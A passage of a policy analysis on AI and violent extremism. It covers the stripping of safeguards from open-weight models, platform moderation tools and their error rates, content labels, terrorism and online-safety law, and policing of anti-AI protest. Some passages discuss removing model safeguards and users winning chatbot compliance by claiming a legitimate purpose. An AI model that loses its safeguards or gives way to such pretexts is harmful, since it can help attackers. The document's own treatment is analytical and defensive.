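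Keeping the strongest models closed gives the public only a short head start. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. In an earlier test by the British and American governments, which simulated a 32-step cyberattack, the open-weight Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the strongest closed American models reached step 28.5.

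How much this delay helps depends on the kind of attack. A delay of a few months gives governments and companies time to prepare for a dangerous new capability, such as giving better advice on biological weapons. It makes no difference to someone who wants help choosing a time and place for a stabbing, because much older models can already discuss that.

Hadley argues that a frontier model stripped of its safeguards and run on private hardware would be a nearly ideal tool for terrorists, since it would be cheap, simple to use and easy to adapt. He takes these criteria from sceptics who think terrorists prefer familiar methods, and adds that such a model would be hard to detect. But he accepts that Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is too large for an individual to run at home. For now, a lone attacker has to choose between a smaller private model and a stronger one on somebody else's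 computers. The danger would grow if a company in a permissive country offered a stripped frontier model to anyone with an account, or if models that run on ordinary computers became good enough.

Hadley does not want to ban open models, which let governments and businesses keep control of their own data. He wants developers to try to strip the safeguards from their own models before release and publish the results, and to limit or cancel the release of a highly capable model if its safeguards can be removed. He knows of no developer that has published such a test for a major open-weight release. He also wants companies that host other developers' models to check customers who run stripped versions on a large scale. That could restore some monitoring for large models, but not for models running on laptops.

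### Knowing what to look for

In their October 2026 recommendations, Czerwinsky and Macdonald argue that general safeguards against "violent extremist content" miss important differences between movements. A filter for gore, slogans and weapons may not catch a jihadist picture of a lion with a religious chant, or a far-right joke about a murderer. They want developers to test models against the language, symbols and habits of particular movements, and to publish the tests in transparency reports and in the documents that accompany new models.

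This would work better for testing than for automatic blocking. Most people who ask for a picture of a lion are not jihadists, and a filter that treated Islamic imagery as suspicious would mainly block ordinary Muslims. Developers would need to look for combinations of signs and check how often they wrongly block harmless users from the same communities.

Czerwinsky and Macdonald also want AI companies and social media platforms to share warning signs routinely. In early 2026, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, set up a group for its members to do this. The Frontier Model Forum brings together the leading AI developers but does not focus on terrorism. Czerwinsky and Macdonald would also include outside researchers and violence-prevention workers in the sharing, because they often know about small websites that would never join an industry scheme.

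If companies share information, they could better deal with people who move from one chatbot to another after a ban. But if one company wrongly bans someone, that person might lose access to all of them without learning why. Companies can avoid much of this risk by exchanging descriptions of extremist tactics and imagery, and sharing details of individual accounts only when a trained reviewer has found evidence of serious danger.

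## What online platforms can do

Unlike AI companies, which can see what users ask for, social media companies mostly see only what users post. They have to pick out extremist material from a much larger number of harmless posts, often without knowing who made it or why. Most of their methods are older than generative AI. Some software recognises files that moderators have seen before, other software estimates whether new files are extremist, and people decide the difficult cases.

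### Recognising known files

Companies can be most confident about material that a moderator has already judged. To find copies of it, they use hash matching, which compares each file's hash, or digital fingerprint, with those of banned files. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a paper by Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, describes two kinds of hash. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so a match almost certainly means the files are identical. A perceptual hash changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly, so it can also reveal a copy that someone has resized or saved in another format.

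In Ofcom's simplified example of perceptual hashing, the software turns a picture grey, shrinks it, divides it into 25 squares and writes a 1 or a 0 for each square, depending on whether it is brighter or darker than average. A copy with a small logo added might differ from the original in one or two digits, while an unrelated picture would typically differ in about half of them. The company decides how many digits may differ for two pictures to count as a match. A looser limit catches more altered copies, but also more unrelated pictures.

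The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which four companies founded in 2017, runs a shared database of such hashes. When a member finds terrorist material, it can add the hash and a descriptive label without sharing user data. If another member's software finds a match, that company can send the post to a reviewer and apply its own rules. Adding a hash does not automatically remove the material from other platforms.

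GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) counts about 2.4 million hashes, which represent only about 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts. One item can have many hashes, partly because people edit and repost it. Almost 120,000 of the hashes relate to a single killing in Udaipur, India, in 2022, which the attackers showed in a video.

The database seems to grow mainly through new versions of old material. It gained about 123,500 hashes in 2025, but GIFCT (2025) had already reported 408,000 distinct items a year earlier. Members also delete entries, so some new items may have replaced old ones. The number of texts has not changed since GIFCT's *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* (2023) described a way to match the words inside PDF files.

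GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025, but its coverage has gaps. X, a founding member, left during the year to concentrate on its own safety work. TikTok joined, but GIFCT did not name it among the members that had connected or were connecting to the database.

Hash matching is most useful just after a filmed attack, when many people repost the same video. GIFCT and its members alerted one another to 113 violent incidents in 2025, and GIFCT activated its formal response procedure 14 times. After an attacker livestreamed his stabbings in Pirkkala, members could add hashes of the footage to the database, which now holds 99 labelled with that attack.

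### Pictures nobody has judged before

A newly generated picture has no entry in any database. Perceptual hashing does not solve this, because it compares whole images rather than what they depict. Ofcom points out that two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while similar photographs of different hamburgers might. Similarly, two propagandists who ask an image generator for a lion will usually get different lions, so banning one image does not block the other.

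Loosening the matching limit would not help much. *Double Down on Defense*, a 2026 paper on image matching, describes the usual system as comparing a new image with stored references. The paper deals with users who alter a known image, so there is still an original to compare. A limit loose enough to catch every generated lion would also catch wildlife photographs.

The weakness is clear in principle, but its practical effect is uncertain. *Malicious Use of AI and the Race to Respond* (Blasiak, 2025) reports growing evidence that extremists use AI to help material evade detection, but considers most of their uses of AI exploratory. The size of GIFCT's database does not show how many posts companies have found with it, so outsiders cannot tell whether its success rate has fallen since image generators became common.

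Companies could instead try to detect that a picture is AI-generated. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) combines a registry of hashes with a model trained to recognise generated images, because a registry can't be expected to include every image on the internet. But detecting that a picture is AI-generated doesn't tell a moderator whether it is harmful. Most generated pictures are harmless, and a real execution video is as dangerous as a generated one. Saltman and Gilmour (2025), who work for GIFCT, say that many established measures against terrorist content apply regardless of how it was made.

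### Classifiers and jokes

A classifier is software that learns from labelled examples and then scores new posts. According to Saltman and Gilmour, platforms use classifiers to recognise the logos of banned groups and to sort text that may contain coded language or attempts at recruitment. Difficult cases go to human reviewers.

Classifiers have the same weakness that Czerwinsky and Macdonald see in AI companies' general filters. They can miss material that makes sense only to someone who knows the phrase or face it refers to, such as a jihadist's use of a lion or a joke about a murderer. The British radio station Fosse 107 reports a similar point from Judy Korn, who runs the Violence Prevention Network in Germany. She said at a TikTok event that nihilistic material does not trigger traditional filters because it has no ideology beyond "destruction and chaos".

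Training a classifier on more jokes would help it catch the ones moderators already know, but it would also flag posts mocking the killer, news reports that show his face, and ordinary pictures of lions. A reviewer can often tell these apart by reading the caption and comments, but needs to know the language and the subculture. An AI working group convened by GIFCT (2025) lists gaps in language and regional coverage, excessive removal and the misclassification of free speech among the limits of current moderation.

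### Why most flags can be wrong

Real threats are rare, which makes automatic moderation unreliable as well as making it hard to set a threshold for police reports. Suppose users publish 10 million posts, of which 1,000 break the platform's rules on extremism. A detector finds 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It produces 950 correct flags and about 10,000 mistaken ones, so about one flag in eleven is correct.

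The company could make the detector stricter about what it flags, or use it only on accounts that already look suspicious. The figures below are also invented.

| Use of the detector | Posts checked | Posts that break the rules | Correct flags | Mistaken flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On everything | 10 million | 1,000 | 950 | about 10,000 | 9% |
| On everything, with a stricter setting | 10 million | 1,000 | 600 | about 100 | 86% |
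| On suspicious accounts only | 10,000 | 500 | 475 | about 10 | 98% |

Each improvement means missing more rule-breaking posts. The stricter setting misses 400 of the 1,000 instead of 50, and checking only suspicious accounts leaves half unexamined. The detector would probably also make more mistakes on suspicious accounts than the table assumes, because some belong to people who study extremists or argue with them and so use the same words.

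If the company removed everything the detector flagged on the ordinary setting, it would delete about ten innocent posts for every extremist one. Automatic removal is easier to defend when a post exactly matches a file that a person has already judged, but even then the match doesn't show why someone posted it. A journalist, for example, may use a few seconds of an execution video in a report.

Human review reduces the harm but takes time. At 30 seconds a post, one person would need about 91 hours to check all the flags, and 30 seconds is very little time to judge a joke in another language. Reviewers who see ten harmless posts for every one that breaks the rules may start approving posts by habit, while those who trust the software may reject them just as readily.

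The mistakes are unlikely to affect all groups equally. *Artificial Intelligence for Counter Extremism* (Craanen, Allen and Atamuradova, 2025) reviewed 52 pieces of literature, drew on expert consultations, and found concern that AI systems inherit prejudices from their training data. Suppose that 5% of the 10 million posts are in Arabic, and that the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of these but only 0.1% of the others. Arabic posts would then receive about 21% of the mistaken flags. A company that published only its overall error rate would hide this difference.

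Platforms have a particular reason to check for such a difference in counter-terrorism. GIFCT's database originally covered only groups on a United Nations sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. GIFCT has since widened its criteria, partly to address what it calls an "Islamist extremist-bias" in the wider field. A system trained on many more jihadist than far-right examples may become better at detecting jihadist content, but also more likely to flag ordinary religious posts.

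Errors in a shared database can affect several companies at once. By the end of 2025, GIFCT members had given feedback on only about 2% of the hashes in its database. Most of the feedback agreed with the original decision, but the hashes members commented on may not be a random sample. Checking the rest is difficult because companies delete the original files after a certain period, and Ofcom notes that a reviewer may be unable to confirm a match without the original. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight*, participants in a discussion of such databases wanted human rights checks to be continuous.

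Removal can also destroy material that researchers study, and some of it, such as a video of an atrocity, may be evidence of a crime. BSR's *Human Rights Assessment* (2021), which GIFCT commissioned, covers the removal and preservation of content in the same chapter. Companies could store removed material for a limited time and let approved researchers and investigators see it. They could also tell users which rule they applied, offer an appeal to a person who reads the language of the post, and publish the share of successful appeals by language.

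### Accounts, networks and conduct

Moderators can learn more from what an account does over time than from one ambiguous picture. A picture of a lion means little by itself, but it means more if the user has also praised attackers, posted the same material from several profiles, and replaced a banned account. Saltman and Gilmour describe software that estimates whether the same person runs two accounts, so that companies can find people who return after a ban.

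Acting against accounts can be efficient because a few people often make much of the material. One account supplied about three-quarters of the pro-Islamic State images that Criezis collected. Closing it would have removed those images without moderators having to judge each one, but copies on other people's accounts would have remained.

An account's behaviour can also be a misleading sign of extremism. Supporters of a legal party may repost its videos in large numbers, as Alternative for Germany asks its followers to do, and campaigners for harmless causes do the same. Banning an account also removes its lawful posts, so a mistaken ban harms the user more than the mistaken deletion of a single picture. Companies therefore need stronger evidence to ban an account than to remove a post.

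Public evidence about the results of platforms' actions is limited. The accounts in ISD's study of jihadist "slop" had all disappeared by the day of publication, but their owners may have opened new ones. A proper evaluation would follow them across platforms and measure how much of their audience they recovered. GIFCT's working group considers such tracking essential for understanding the threat, but acknowledges that privacy makes it difficult.

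### Reach, and content that breaks no law

Platforms can leave a post online but stop recommending it. This suits doubtful cases, because a mistake reduces someone's audience without silencing them. TikTok began recommending jihadist videos to ISD's researchers after they had watched a few. Limiting recommendations might have prevented this even before moderators had decided about each video. However, users may not know that a platform has limited their posts, in which case they cannot appeal.

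In European data, companies rarely choose a label over a stronger measure. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) examined a database of moderation decisions that platforms report to the EU. It found about 153 million reports classified as concerning synthetic media between September 2023 and April 2026. About 19 million involved demotion, which means showing a post to fewer people, and only 1.4 million involved a label, which was also less common than removal. The database counts reports rather than separate posts, and many of the posts may have broken rules unrelated to AI.

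Some platforms have gone further and limited AI-made material in general. The trade-press article *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*, from Compare the Cloud, describes this as a trend. Platforms can apply such a rule without judging anyone's politics, but it penalises harmless artists along with propagandists. Outsiders cannot measure its effect on extremist audiences without knowing what the feeds would otherwise have shown.

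Much far-right AI imagery is legal, but a private company can still ban it from its platform. Ghayda Hassan, then chair of GIFCT's advisory committee, called hate speech, propaganda and misinformation of this kind "lawful but awful" in its 2024 report. The case for a ban is strongest when a false image could lead to immediate violence, as with the image of armed Muslim men that spread within hours of the Southport murders.

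A general ban on far-right AI content would be much harder to justify. A platform would have to decide which parties count as far right, and could remove one side's campaign pictures before an election while leaving its opponents' pictures online. The ban would still allow the same message in a hand-made drawing. It would also seem to confirm the belief, common on the far right, that technology companies censor the far right.

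Platforms can apply rules against deception and hatred to every political party. A company could act against a photorealistic image of an invented crime scene, fake accounts such as those of AI-generated women who comment on German politics, or an image that dehumanises an ethnic group. It would leave up a cartoon that only argues for less immigration. These rules miss some harmful propaganda, because a campaign can make people hostile to immigrants with images that are neither deceptive nor openly hateful.

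### Labels and provenance marks

A provenance mark records where a file came from. The best-known system, Content Credentials, attaches information to a file and can identify the company whose AI made it. Other systems hide a watermark in the image itself. A platform can read the mark and label the file for users.

Marks identifying AI-made content often fail to reach users. The AI Incident Database describes a test in which The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms. None kept the credentials or let users see them, and only YouTube indicated in any way that the video was AI-made.

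A larger test by the news site Indicator produced slightly better results. Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169, or about a third. Results were still inconsistent when it tested more than 200 items in March 2026, partly because companies do not all read the marks that others put on AI content. According to IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, Instagram recognised some images from Meta's own AI, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

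Labels seem to be rarer still on misleading material. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports that only 16.5% of the AI-made misinformation in its sample carried a visible label. However, *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), which collected 10,722 posts from four platforms and coded 500 by hand, warns that identifying AI material by eye is inherently uncertain.

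Even a perfect system would cover only tools whose makers add marks, and users of open-weight models can choose tools that do not. An unmarked picture is therefore not necessarily real. Labels also help only when viewers would otherwise be deceived. They could have warned people that the migrants in the altered photographs of Budapest were invented, but viewers can already tell that an image of a carrot as a caliph is not real.

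### Language models as moderators and counsellors

A language model can compare a post with a written rule, so a company can change the rule without first collecting thousands of new examples. The model can also assess a picture together with its caption and replies, and explain its decision to a reviewer. This could help with jokes that simpler classifiers misjudge.

The model would be most useful as a second check. Suppose it examined all the flags in the earlier example, kept 90% of the correct ones and dismissed 90% of the mistaken ones. Reviewers would receive 855 correct flags and about 1,000 mistaken ones, so nearly half would be right and the number to review would fall by more than 80%. However, the platform would miss another 95 extremist posts.

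These benefits depend on the model making different mistakes from the classifier. If both learned to associate Arabic religious phrases with terrorism, the model would confirm the classifier's error. Users could also influence the model through what they write. In Tech Against Terrorism's tests, chatbots complied much more often when the user claimed a legitimate purpose, so a moderating model might wrongly allow a post because it claims to be educational. No public study appears to have compared language models with trained reviewers on the same extremist posts from a live platform. Such a study should report results separately for each language and ideology.

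Companies could also use AI to answer extremist claims instead of removing them. Millar (2026) argues that the technologies extremists exploit can also support prevention. Craanen and colleagues found that research has included sending counter-messages to people whose online behaviour suggests they are vulnerable. The conspiracy theory experiments are somewhat encouraging, but their participants had agreed to take part.

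Choosing whom to approach raises the same problem as choosing which posts to remove. If only one in eleven people selected is drawn to extremism, the other ten receive a message implying that the platform suspects them. A young Muslim who has only read about the war in Gaza might reasonably resent that. Offering a conversation to anyone who searches for an extremist group or theory would be less intrusive, because the user has already shown an interest in the subject and can ignore the offer. A company should also say that the adviser is a machine, because hiding this could destroy trust if users found out.

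No evaluation has shown that AI counter-messages reduce recruitment or violence. Researchers could randomly offer some users a conversation with an AI and others none, then compare what the two groups watch and post over the following months. Violence is too rare for such a trial to show whether the conversations reduce it.

### Small platforms and encrypted messages

Small companies may have no specialist staff and only a few moderators, but they can use some of the large companies' tools. Facebook released its software for hashing pictures and videos free of charge (*Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*, 2019). GIFCT also gives prospective members free help with writing rules and reports, but to join they must meet its criteria, which include a public commitment to human rights.

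Small companies that use free software still need reviewers who understand Somali or far-right slang. They could share reviewers with other companies, or pay a specialist organisation for help with difficult cases. Some platforms do not want help, because they attract users by promising to remove as little as possible. Stricter moderation elsewhere may push extremists onto these platforms. That can still reduce harm if it separates propagandists from the large audiences on TikTok or X, but users who follow them may encounter less disagreement there.

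Many Telegram channels that researchers study are public, so the company can moderate them much as another platform would. Only the sender and recipient can read end-to-end encrypted messages, but the company can still act on reports from recipients, remove public invitation links, and limit how many groups an account can join or how often it can forward a message. These measures mostly affect mass distribution, and a private conversation between two plotters will go unreported unless one of them changes his mind.

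One proposal is to check files on the user's phone before encryption. Ofcom warns that this makes the system harder to protect, because an attacker can study the software on the phone and may extract parts of the matching method or the database. Users also cannot inspect a list of hashes to confirm that it contains only terrorist material, so a government could press a company to add pictures of a protest or a banned book. Matching on phones would still miss newly generated images, so it would check everyone's private messages but catch mainly propaganda that companies already know.

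## Law, policing and public policy

Police can already arrest someone for planning an attack, whether the advice came from a chatbot, a book or a friend. The newer question is what the law requires of the companies that run chatbots and platforms. Legislators wrote most of the existing rules for social media, and those rules are poorly suited to private conversations with a chatbot.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Does it cover chatbots? | Penalty |
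|---|---|---|---|
| EU terrorist content regulation | Services that host users' public posts | AI-made posts, but not private chats | Up to 4% of worldwide turnover for persistent failure to obey removal orders |
| EU Digital Services Act | Hosts, platforms and search engines | In part | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act | Developers and users of AI systems | Yes | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million for developers of general-purpose models |
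| UK Online Safety Act | Services where users share material, and search services | Some, under the act as first passed | Up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million |
| US bill on yearly assessments | The Department of Homeland Security | Only as a subject of study | None |
| OpenAI's promises to Canada | OpenAI | Yes | None in statute |

### What the law requires

EU Regulation 2021/784 lets an authority in any member state order a hosting service to remove terrorist material within one hour. Material published for journalism, education, art or research is exempt. If someone posts a chatbot's attack instructions on a forum, the regulation applies as it would if a person had written them. It does not apply when the chatbot gives the same instructions to one user in private, because nobody has published them.

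The broader Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess every year how their services spread illegal material or threaten public security, and then to reduce those risks. Other laws determine what is illegal, so the Act does not ban anti-immigrant cartoons that those laws allow. Article 18 also requires any hosting service to inform the authorities promptly when it learns of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life has happened or is likely to happen, even if the danger is not imminent.

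It is unclear whether Article 18 covers chatbots. A company that stores its users' conversations is arguably hosting them, but legislators had in mind services that store and pass on what users upload. If Article 18 does cover chatbots, a European case like Tumbler Ridge would raise a legal question for OpenAI as well as a question about its policy.

The AI Act is the only law in the table designed to regulate AI models themselves. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents, even if they release the models openly. A code of practice that developers can sign to show compliance singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This list is much better suited to preventing rare catastrophes than small attacks such as stabbings.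 A developer could follow the code and still offer a chatbot that tells a teenager planning an attack when a building is busiest.

The AI Act bans systems that manipulate people in ways likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot built to recruit terrorists might well break that rule, but a fine is unlikely to deter an armed group.

Britain's Online Safety Act requires services to assess the risk of terrorist material and remove it when they find it. In November 2024 Ofcom explained that the act covers chatbots if users can share the output with one another or if the chatbot searches several websites. That left out some chatbots that talk to only one user at a time. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

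Jonathan Hall, then the terrorism reviewer, pointed out in 2024 that only people can commit terrorism offences, and that it is hard to say who is legally responsible for a statement a chatbot generates. In his July 2025 report he recommended that the government consider an offence of creating or possessing a computer program designed to stir up racial or religious hatred. The offence would apply to individuals as well as companies. It could cover someone who builds a chatbot to praise Islamic State, but prosecutors would have to prove what he designed it for, which would be difficult if he called it satire. It would not cover an ordinary chatbot that agrees too readily with a violent user.

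The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, a US bill, would require the Department of Homeland Security to report to Congress every year for five years on how terrorist groups use generative AI. It would place no duties on companies. The House of Representatives passed the bill in November 2025 and sent it to the Senate. It will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027. Regular assessments could be useful because most counts of AI-assisted plots come from private researchers who use different definitions.

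The First Amendment limits how far American lawmakers can restrict extremist propaganda. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government can punish advocacy of violence only if the speech is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. Most extremist propaganda is therefore lawful in the United States, whether or not it is made with AI. Serious threats are not protected, and neither is expert help given knowingly to a foreign group the government has designated as terrorist.

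American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that it did, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a 14-year-old's suicide. Courts would probably strike down a law that required chatbots to refuse to express certain opinions. A duty to test models or report credible threats would be more likely to survive, though companies could object that the government was forcing them to speak.

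Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report dangerous users when the Tumbler Ridge attack happened. An online harms bill, which mainly covered social media, had lapsed in January 2025. Federal privacy law allows but does not require a company to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life. After the attack, ministers pressed OpenAI for promises about police contacts and detection, which it later made. This was faster than passing a law, but the promises apply only to OpenAI, and there is no statutory penalty for breaking them.

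### The UN's "acceleration gap"

In September 2026 the secretariat of the UN Security Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee (CTED) published a study of terrorist propaganda. CTED warned that groups adapt so quickly that an "acceleration gap" has opened between their strategies and government laws and policies. According to Global Issues' *Terrorist propaganda is outpacing global efforts to stop it, UN report finds* (2026), CTED found that propaganda had become part of how groups recruit, raise money and govern territory. Its examples include al-Shabaab, ISKP, the Pakistani Taliban and JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel.

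Besides AI, CTED draws attention to groups that modify or design video games, communities that share footage of killings, and propaganda that mixes symbols and grievances from several ideologies. The summary does not measure the gap between groups adopting a tactic and governments responding to it, for example by comparing how long each took.

Even when new legislation is slow, authorities can sometimes apply existing laws to new uses of AI. The EU's one-hour removal orders apply to AI-made cartoons that few people had imagined when the regulation passed, because the regulation covers content regardless of how it was made. A law written around one product will become outdated faster.

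CTED wants governments to treat propaganda as something that helps terrorist groups operate, while respecting human rights. This is easier when a group uses propaganda to raise money or find recruits than when it exploits a local grievance, because other people may be making the same complaint lawfully.

### How American agencies began to speak of anti-technology extremism

This difficulty is acute with opposition to AI. In September 2025 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7, on domestic terrorism and political violence, which lists anti-Americanism and hostility to capitalism among the beliefs behind recent attacks. That December, a fusion centre in Philadelphia, an office where local, state and federal agencies share intelligence, warned that "domestic violent extremists" were probably interested in attacking AI data centres.

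Sledge and Biddle (2026), in *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*, published the bulletin, which stated that there was no specific information about any plan to attack data centres in the area. Its evidence included a post by someone who wanted to "burn down" data centres, a Facebook meme, and references to the fictional anti-robot movement in the novel *Dune*. It also listed as an indicator of risk "disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning protest or speech that is disruptive but constitutionally protected. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) could not independently verify the document, and reported that about three of its 13 pages covered data centres.

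In May 2026 Wired obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres. Information for Practice's *US Law Enforcement Warns of ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Hatred Grows* reproduces Wired's description of a national shift, following the president's memorandum, towards surveilling a "worryingly broad category" of people and activities.

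The most quoted passage in the leak came from a New York bureau rather than the Department of Homeland Security. According to Tom's Hardware, the bureau predicted that the turmoil caused by AI over the next five years might fuel protests that turn into civil unrest and "anti-tech violent extremist activity". Attack of the Fanboy, a gaming site that summarised the documents, identifies the bureau as the New York Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau and reports that no earlier public Homeland Security document used the term. The label therefore seems to have spread partly from local police, through the same networks that carried the Philadelphia bulletin.

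The shooting at an Indianapolis councilman's home in April 2026 makes the general warning look more reasonable than it did in December. But the Philadelphia bulletin concerned facilities in another state, and a list of angry posts and protests would not have helped police identify the gunman. Pennsylvania also had reason to be careful, because in 2010 its governor apologised after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of fracking.

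In September 2026 the Justice Department warned that anyone who furthers the goals of a foreign power in public activities, including demonstrations, must notify the government. The notice does not mention any particular protest. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, connects it to posts in which Trump blamed China for opposition to AI, the first of them published two days earlier. The timing makes that connection plausible but does not prove it. The Foreign Agents Registration Act applies to people who act at the request or under the direction of a foreign principal, so a resident who merely wants the same outcome as China does not have to register, though some protesters may not know that.

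Wilkins (2026), in *The Number of Regular People Being Arrested for Protesting Data Centers*, counted at least 37 arrests linked to data-centre protests in the United States between January and 3 August 2026. In 12 other cases, police intervened to stop protesters or speakers from confronting officials. One of the people arrested was a maintenance manager in Hobart, Indiana, who had refused to identify himself before speaking at a public meeting about an Amazon data centre. He told a television station that police arrested him when he asked why they were removing him. Police accused him of trespass and disorderly conduct.

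The count probably misses arrests that no journalist covered, and it does not show how many were justified. An arrest for trespass is also weak evidence of extremism. If analysts counted such arrests as signs of growing militancy, strict policing of meetings could make militancy appear to be growing, even though the policing was meant to prevent it.

### Companies that monitor their critics

In September 2026, Boguslaw reported in The American Prospect that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose the rapid development of AI. A job advertisement for an intelligence specialist listed activism alongside terrorism and crime among the "global threats" to track. An Anthropic security manager said on a podcast that Samdesk, a risk-detection firm, had given an hour's warning that organisers had brought forward a protest. Anthropic used the warning to take an executive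 into a hotel through a service entrance.

Boguslaw calls this a "pre-crime" approach, which is his own term, though one of Anthropic's security managers described the goal as "predictive and preventative" threat management. The company did not answer the magazine's questions. *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle* (Ulaş, 2026), a Turkish news report, states that Anthropic rejects the allegations but does not quote its reply. In July the company had told The Wall Street Journal that it tracks concerning behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process" to notice escalation early. The newspaper reported that Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several people involved in incidents the company reported to the police.

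The evidence supports a narrower criticism than the word "pre-crime" suggests. Routing an executive around a demonstration does not stop anyone from demonstrating, and the attack on Sam Altman's home gave AI companies a good reason to look for threats. But an advertisement that lists activism as a threat encourages staff to treat lawful opposition as suspicious. Outsiders cannot tell whether a peaceful organiser could become a person of interest, how long the company would keep the record, or who else would see it. The finding that Anthropic already knew of several people it reported would also be more informative if we knew how many people it tracked who never did anything.

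Public hostility may also make AI companies less careful about whom they report to the police. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* quotes a legal expert who thinks this hostility will press companies to "over-disclose", giving the police names of people who should not be targets.

Designating AI as critical infrastructure, the status that dams and hospitals have, could increase this exchange of information. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called on the government to do so in August 2026. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reports that the designation would give the industry access to federal services and make CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, responsible for helping to protect models and data centres against cyberattacks.

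*AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) cites unnamed sources who believe the main effect of information sharing between companies and agencies would be more surveillance of AI's critics. Nobody can check their reasons, and a cyberattack on a data centre is a real danger. Congress could address both risks by limiting the sharing to cyberattacks and credible threats of violence, and by barring any sharing of information about lawful protest.

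### Early warning and lawful opposition

Some attackers give signs before they act, and the man accused of attacking Altman's home reportedly did. Local councillors usually have no security staff, so a police force that takes threats against them seriously could save lives. This is the best argument for early warning, which requires the police to look for threats and preparations for violence but not to monitor everyone who dislikes data centres.

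The argument against a broad extremism label is partly about fairness and partly about safety. If an extremism report includes residents who spoke at a meeting, they may conclude that lawful opposition is useless or dangerous. Most will give up their opposition, but a few may decide that violence is the only option left, and people who already believed this can cite the report as proof.

The best historical comparison is with nuclear power. Rucht's 1990 study, *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles*, compared the anti-nuclear movements in the United States, France and West Germany and found that government responses mattered at least as much as the openness of the political system. Governments that talked to opponents early and made regulatory concessions avoided the worst escalation, whereas dismissal and repression radicalised movements. At the French site of Creys-Malville in 1977, police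 killed one protester and injured more than 100, and parts of a movement that had begun peacefully moved towards sabotage.

A comparison of three countries cannot establish whether repression causes violence. Governments may use more force against movements that are already more violent, which would make repression look like the cause of violence that came first. The French protesters also faced a national programme, while many American data centres need approval from a local council, which gives opponents more places to win. Rucht himself argued that political openness alone was too simple to explain the variety of movements and tactics. His comparison still gives governments a reason to expect that treating opponents as extremists may harm security as well as liberty.

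The police could reduce that harm if they judged people by their conduct rather than their opinions. Threatening a named councillor, watching an executive's home or collecting weapons should prompt an investigation whatever the person thinks of AI, but wanting a pause in AI development should not. Even very radical aims are a poor predictor of violence. The Lowy Institute points out that the group Anti-Tech Revolution wants to dismantle the whole technological system, but by legal and non-violent means.

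The EU's AI Act bans the use of AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. American fusion centres could similarly require each bulletin to identify the threatening conduct behind its warning, and could remove lawful protest from the list of indicators. An independent reviewer could then check a sample of bulletins and publish how many warnings had led to evidence of a crime.

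### Measures aimed at the grievance

Governments can also address the causes of people's anger. One proposal is to make somebody responsible for each important automated decision, so that a person who loses a benefit or a job knows whom to ask. This would narrow the accountability gap, but it could make an official or manager a target, as happened to the councillor who openly supported a data centre. An office with a duty to reply would give people an answer without publishing an individual's name.

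People affected by a decision need a way to appeal it more than they need a named contact who cannot change it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people some protection from fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. Where such decisions are allowed, people can usually demand that a human intervene, and can contest the result. An organisation can try to avoid these rules by having a clerk approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's highest court limited that tactic in 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Appeals will still frustrate people if they take months or if the reviewer always upholds the automated decision.

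Local consent could help with data centres. A council could publish the expected use of water and electricity before it negotiates, hold a binding vote, and make the developer pay for new power lines. Wilkins found that the people arrested shared a feeling that elected officials were deferring to technology companies instead of their constituents. A binding vote addresses this feeling directly and makes the decision the whole community's, so that one councillor does not carry the blame.

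Local consent to data centres would not satisfy everyone. People who lose a vote may still be angry, and rich towns may refuse data centres that are then built in poorer towns. Local consent would also do little to address the concerns of someone who fears human extinction, or an anarchist who objects to the military use of AI.

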